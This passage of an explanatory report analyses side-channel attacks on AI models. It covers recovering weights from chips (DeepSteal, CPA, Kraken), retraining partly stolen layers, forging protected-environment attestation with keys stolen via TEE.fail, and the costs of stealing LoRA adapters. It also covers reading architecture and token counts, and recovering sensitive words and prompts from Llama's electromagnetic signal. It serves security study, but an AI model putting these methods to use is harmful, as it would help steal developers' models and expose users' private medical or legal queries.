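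DeepSteal recovers only some of the weights' bits. The attacker then uses some of the owner's training or test data to train a copy whose weights must match those bits. Coqueret and colleagues report that this worked on 8-bit versions of VGG-11 and ResNet-34, which has 34 layers and is much deeper than the networks in the attacks that use kinks. Training fills in the missing bits with values that work but may not be the original ones, so the recovery is functional. The number of bits to read grows in proportion to the model's size, and each bit takes much longer to read than it would over an open connection.

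Encryption is the obvious defence against reading a bus, and several processors offer protected environments that encrypt everything they store in memory. In TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, researchers inserted a device between a server's DDR5 memory and its processor and recorded the encrypted data. The processors always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way, so an attacker can recognise repeated values. These patterns are a side channel, and the researchers used them to recover secret keys belonging to Intel's and AMD's protected environments. They mainly targeted keys and didn't read a model's weights off the bus.

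The same device wouldn't fit most data-centre GPUs, because their memory sits in the same package as the processor. But the stolen keys can still put models on those GPUs at risk. A protected environment uses such keys to prove to a customer that it is genuine, so an attacker who has them can forge that proof. A company might then send its model to a machine it wrongly believes is protected, and the machine's operator could copy the weights from ordinary memory.

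## What does recovering part of a model already give an attacker?

An attacker who runs out of traces or money partway through a network still has the layers already recovered. These layers make it easier to train a working copy and to build adversarial examples. An attacker may also need only part of a model if its owner started from a public one and changed little of it. A chip's signal can also expose a model's design or a user's text without exposing any weights.

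### Retraining the missing layers

Early layers take the least work to recover because they need the fewest traces and usually contain the fewest weights. In the small eight-layer network, the first four layers hold about 65,000 of the 550,000 weights. At BarraCUDA's 6 minutes per weight, one GPU would need about nine months to analyze them, compared with 6.3 years for the whole network.

Qaiss and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with such a partial result. They kept the layers that their simulated attack had recovered, gave the remaining layers fresh starting weights, and trained the network on labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. They used up to 50,000 pictures, evenly divided among the classes, and measured how many it took to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy (at least 83.35% for the small network).

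The small network, VGG-11 and ResNet-18 all needed substantially fewer training images when the attack had recovered more layers. This is probably because the recovered layers already turn pixels into useful features, such as edges and textures, so the network only has to learn how to combine them.

The researchers then built adversarial examples from the retrained networks and tested them on the original, using the same method and limits as for the complete copies. They trained three networks for each case and took the median success rate. The fewer layers the attack had recovered, the closer the success rate fell to that of a surrogate trained from scratch. This makes sense because the method traces the effect of each pixel through every layer, and a retrained layer may respond differently from the original.

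Security researchers call full knowledge of a model's architecture and weights white-box access, which Adnan Siraj Rakin describes in Computer Architecture Today as extremely powerful. An attacker who has recovered a few layers has more than a surrogate model but less than white-box access.

Retraining could also complete an attack that nearly succeeded. The ResNet-18 attack failed only in the second-to-last layer. If that layer is the network's last convolution, it holds about 2.4 million weights, a fifth of the total. The attacker could train it and the final layer on ordinary pictures instead of running a longer attack.

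DeepSteal also combined stolen and trained weights, but it started with only part of each weight, while an attacker using CPA has nearly complete early layers and nothing useful from the later ones.

### Finding the layer where recovery failed

Before retraining, the attacker has to decide which layers to keep. They can look at the correlations to do this, since they don't have the true weights to compare against. Where recovery works, the best candidate for a weight has a clearly higher correlation than most others. Qaiss and colleagues found that this gap shrinks significantly at the layer where extraction fails.

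The gap in fit between candidates can shrink when a layer's inputs hardly vary, because many candidates then fit the traces almost equally well. It can also shrink when the attacker has calculated the inputs from very inaccurate weights, because then no candidate fits well, not even the true one.

A clear gap in correlation between the best candidate and unrelated ones shows an attacker that a recovered weight is roughly right, but not that it is exact. At BarraCUDA's estimated noise level, 12.24 million traces would put the true candidate's correlation about 8 standard deviations above zero, while the highest of 35,000 unrelated candidates would reach about 4. Yet in the simulation with those settings and a trained network, only 33.9% of the first layer's weights were exactly right, probably in part because candidates close to the true values scored almost as well.

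As another check, the attacker can cut the network at several points, retrain each version and keep the most accurate one. For networks of this size, this takes little effort compared with the extraction.

### How much are a few layers worth?

All the retraining experiments started from noise-free traces, so they show how useful recovered layers are to an attacker but not how many could be recovered from a real chip. With realistic noise, the simulated attack recovered almost none of the second layer. Even a complete first layer, like the one recovered in *Kraken*, is only a small part of a model. In the eight-layer network, it contains 864 weights, and the attacker would still have to train the other 99.8%.

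An attacker may get much of the same benefit from a public network. Qaiss and colleagues compared their partial copies with surrogates trained from scratch, but an attacker can also download a network trained on ImageNet and adapt it. Alhalawani and colleagues did this in their own attack, to recognise words in pictures of a chip's electromagnetic signal. In a trial with 30 words, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet was right 98.3% of the time, while the best network trained from scratch was right 23.9% of the time. The two networks had different designs, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, if layers trained on everyday photographs help this much with pictures of signals, they should also help with most camera images.

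Stolen layers probably have a bigger advantage over public ones for crafting adversarial examples, because such examples depend on how the target network responds to each pixel. A public network can provide good general features, but not the target's own.

The saving in labelled pictures also matters less if the device displays its answers. The attacker already needs thousands of different pictures to record the traces, and the device labels each one as it processes it. Those labels include the model's mistakes, but an attacker who wants a copy of the model may not mind. Recovered layers should save the most effort where suitable pictures are scarce, though the attacker also needs such pictures to record the traces.

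### LoRA adapters

Many developers adapt an existing language model to their own task instead of training one from scratch. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common way to do this cheaply. It leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small set of new ones, called an adapter. If the original matrix is W, the adapted layer computes

y = W·x + B·(A·x)

where x is the layer's input. A reduces the input to a short list of r numbers, and B expands that list to the size of the layer's output. The length r is the adapter's rank. Only A and B change during training.

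Horvath and colleagues propose adapters as a target for side-channel attacks. If the base model is public, the attacker can identify it from the side-channel signal, download it, and recover only the adapter. The base model and adapter together make a complete copy of the developer's model.

Llama 3.2 1B shows how much smaller this target is. Suppose a developer adds rank-8 adapters to the query and value matrices in all 16 blocks. Each query matrix turns 2,048 numbers into 2,048, and each value matrix turns 2,048 numbers into 512. The adapters in one block then contain

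- 8 × 2,048 + 2,048 × 8 = 32,768 weights for the query matrix
- 8 × 2,048 + 512 × 8 = 20,480 weights for the value matrix

That makes 53,248 weights per block and about 852,000 in total, or one for every 1,450 weights in the model.

A developer can also merge the adapter into the model by adding B·A to W before shipping it. This saves the device extra work, and the chip never computes with A and B separately. The attacker would then have to look for the changes in the full query and value matrices, which contain 84 million weights. The table uses BarraCUDA's 6 minutes per weight and the earlier price of $2.16 per GPU-hour.

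| Target | Weights | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 852,000 | 9.7 years | $184,000 |
| Merged query and value matrices | 84 million | 960 years | $18 million |
| Whole model | 1.24 billion | 14,000 years | $270 million |

### Would an adapter really be easier to steal?

The costs in the table assume that each partial sum contains one unknown weight, which wasn't the case on the GPU in Kraken's experiment. Horvath and colleagues argue that an adapter has so few weights that stealing one would still be practical for someone with adequate computing resources, even with a 44-bit search per weight.

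With 4,000 averaged traces, the 44-bit search for 852,000 weights would take about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, more than twice the arithmetic needed to train all of Llama 3.2 1B. At a tenth of an RTX 3080's theoretical speed, the search would need about 1,600 GPU-years and cost around $30 million. A large company or a state could pay this, but training a similar adapter would cost a tiny fraction as much. The search also works only if the attacker can hold the rest of each sum constant, which real text doesn't allow.

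Attacking adapters doesn't avoid the problem of depth either, because in this example all 16 blocks have them. To calculate the exact inputs to the last block, the attacker has to recover the adapters in the 15 blocks before it. But unlike someone attacking a secret model, they can use the public weights to estimate the inputs to every block before recovering anything. It's unclear how well CPA would work with these estimates, since even a small error in an input changes the last bits of the partial sums.

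For a merged adapter, the difference between the old and new matrices has rank 8, so eight suitable rows and eight suitable columns determine all the rest. In theory, this brings the number of weights an attacker must recover back to about 850,000. But the recovered values would have to be almost perfect, and rounding could hide many of a small adapter's changes because neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart.

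Merging may even make the search easier, because most of the new weights should be close to public ones. If each weight had only eight plausible values, eight weights together would have 8^8, or about 17 million, combinations, far fewer than the 22 trillion in the 44-bit search. The attacker could guess all eight weights at once while the model processed ordinary text, without having to keep anything constant. Weights near zero would need more candidate values, because an adapter can change them by a large proportion. Kraken's estimate doesn't include this shortcut, which would need to be tested on a noisy chip.

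Horvath and colleagues tested their method on only three of Llama's ordinary weights and did not extract an adapter. They point out that adapters would also be a smaller target for near-field attacks, where their method works better. Even then, a thief might find it easier to collect the device's answers and train a new adapter on them, unless the developer's training data covered cases the thief wouldn't think to ask about.

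### What quantization gives away

Quantization means storing weights as small whole numbers to save memory and time. Programs usually scale each block of weights to fill the available range, so an attacker knows before measuring anything that the block contains an extreme value.

Suppose a block contains the weights 0.02, −0.05, 0.10 and −0.40, and the program stores each weight as a whole number between −7 and 7. It multiplies them all by 7/0.40, or 17.5, and rounds the results to 0, −1, 2 and −7. The weight furthest from zero becomes 7 or −7, whatever its original value.

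This information reveals very little about the block, though Horvath and colleagues call it important. The attacker doesn't know which weight has the extreme value, or whether it is positive or negative. Consider a block of 32 weights stored as whole numbers from −127 to 127. If all values were equally likely, 22% of possible blocks would contain a 127 or −127, so knowing that the real block contains one would give the attacker about 2 of the 256 bits needed to identify it. For a block of 32 4-bit weights, 99% of possible blocks contain an extreme value, so the attacker would learn almost nothing. An extreme value is more informative in trained models because their weights cluster around zero, but it still leaves nearly all of the block unknown.

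The rule could be more useful for checking results. If a recovered block contains no extreme value, at least one of its weights must be wrong. But the check misses most mistakes. In a block of 32 weights with one extreme value, an error in a single randomly chosen weight has only a 1 in 32 chance of removing that value.

To rebuild the model, the attacker also needs the scale of each block, which this rule doesn't reveal.

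### Reading the architecture

Attackers can often work out the types and sizes of a model's layers from side-channel signals. They usually narrow the possibilities in advance, for example by assuming that kernels are square and that the network uses one of a few common activation functions. Horváth and colleagues warn that physical attacks on neural networks depend heavily on the platform, so a method that works on one chip may fail on another.

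Timing alone can leave several designs possible. On the Raspberry Pi that Alhalawani and colleagues measured, Llama's final matrix took about 22.5 milliseconds. The matrix has 2,048 weights for each of 128,256 tokens, so applying it takes about 263 million multiplications. A matrix with twice the width and half the vocabulary would need as many and might take about the same time. The attacker can narrow the options by comparing other layers or checking the designs of known models.

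If the model is secret, knowing its architecture gives the attacker a starting point for CPA and lets them train a surrogate with the same layers, but it doesn't reveal the learned weights.

For an adapted public model, the architecture can be much more useful, because it may lead the attacker to a file containing nearly all of the weights. This is the first step of Kraken's proposed attack. But models with different weights can share an architecture, as do the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The attacker would need to compare the model's answers to find out which version the device runs.

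### Counting tokens and requests

A language model goes through all its layers once for each token it generates, so an observer can count the tokens in an answer. Horvath and colleagues could see each token clearly in their GPU's signal. In the recordings by Alhalawani and colleagues, a five-token answer appeared as one long stretch, in which the model processed the prompt and produced the first token, followed by four shorter ones.

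The count shows how long an answer is and helps an attacker line up traces for other attacks. An observer who knows the hardware may also be able to estimate the prompt's length from the first stretch. Such patterns can hint at the subject, though neither length directly reveals the words. Alhalawani and colleagues cite an attack called Whisper Leak, which infers the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of encrypted data packets.

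Batch size also affects the signal. In Kraken's tests, larger batches took longer, but the time did not grow in proportion to the batch. An observer would therefore need reference measurements from the same model and hardware to estimate the batch size. Longer prompts could also cause a similar delay. A competitor might use the estimate to judge how busy a service is, and a thief could use it to judge how hard the traces would be to analyze, but neither could learn the content of the requests from it.

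### Recovering words and prompts

Alhalawani and colleagues went further and tried to recover the text itself. They attacked the instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose weights are already public. The victim is the person using the device, who may have chosen a local model to keep medical or legal questions private.

In these attacks, unlike in CPA, the attacker first records a reference device while it generates known words, then trains an image classifier to recognise those words in pictures of the signal. The attacker can then guess a word from a single trace of the victim's device. The researchers recorded about 2,400 traces for each of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression". Their classifier identified the right word in 97.2% of the test traces, compared with 2% for random guessing. With 250 training traces per word, it still got 89.0% right.

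This classifier always chooses one of its 50 words, even when the model has generated a different word. But its confidence was often just as high for medical words that were not in its training data, so an attacker might still learn that the conversation was about health.

The second attack, described earlier, estimates the numbers entering the final matrix, so it covers the whole vocabulary. It needed more recordings than the classifier and failed completely with 250 per word. For 25 new words, the correct token was often among the top 100 guesses but never among the top five. An attacker could use such a list to guess the subject of the text but could not read the text itself.

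The third attack aims to recover the prompt. A language model's internal numbers depend on all the text it has processed, so they contain information about the prompt. The researchers ran about 2.7 million public prompts through Llama and trained a second model to reconstruct each prompt from these numbers. They then applied the second model to numbers estimated from the chip's signal. In 1,024 tests, it recovered the prompt's secret keyword 88.7% of the time, and the reconstructed prompts were close in meaning to the originals.

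This evidence is limited because every test prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by the keyword, and the researchers measured the signal as the model was about to produce that keyword. An attacker who could read the output would already know the secret part of the prompt. The reconstruction also included the instruction to repeat the words, so it recovered something beyond the next token. But the tests don't show whether the method could recover a private question from an answer that doesn't repeat it.

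The attacker also had favourable conditions. The researchers fixed the processor's speed and used an electrical marker to find the right part of each trace. The training and test traces came from the same set of recordings, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on a different device. The researchers expect that an attacker could handle changing conditions and find the right moment without a marker. They did not test GPUs, which they expect to be harder to attack because they are faster and compute in parallel.

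Keeping the weights secret would block the second and third attacks in their current form, because both use the public model. It might not stop the classifier attack, which needs only a similar device and a way to make the model produce chosen words. Anyone who buys the same product could have both.
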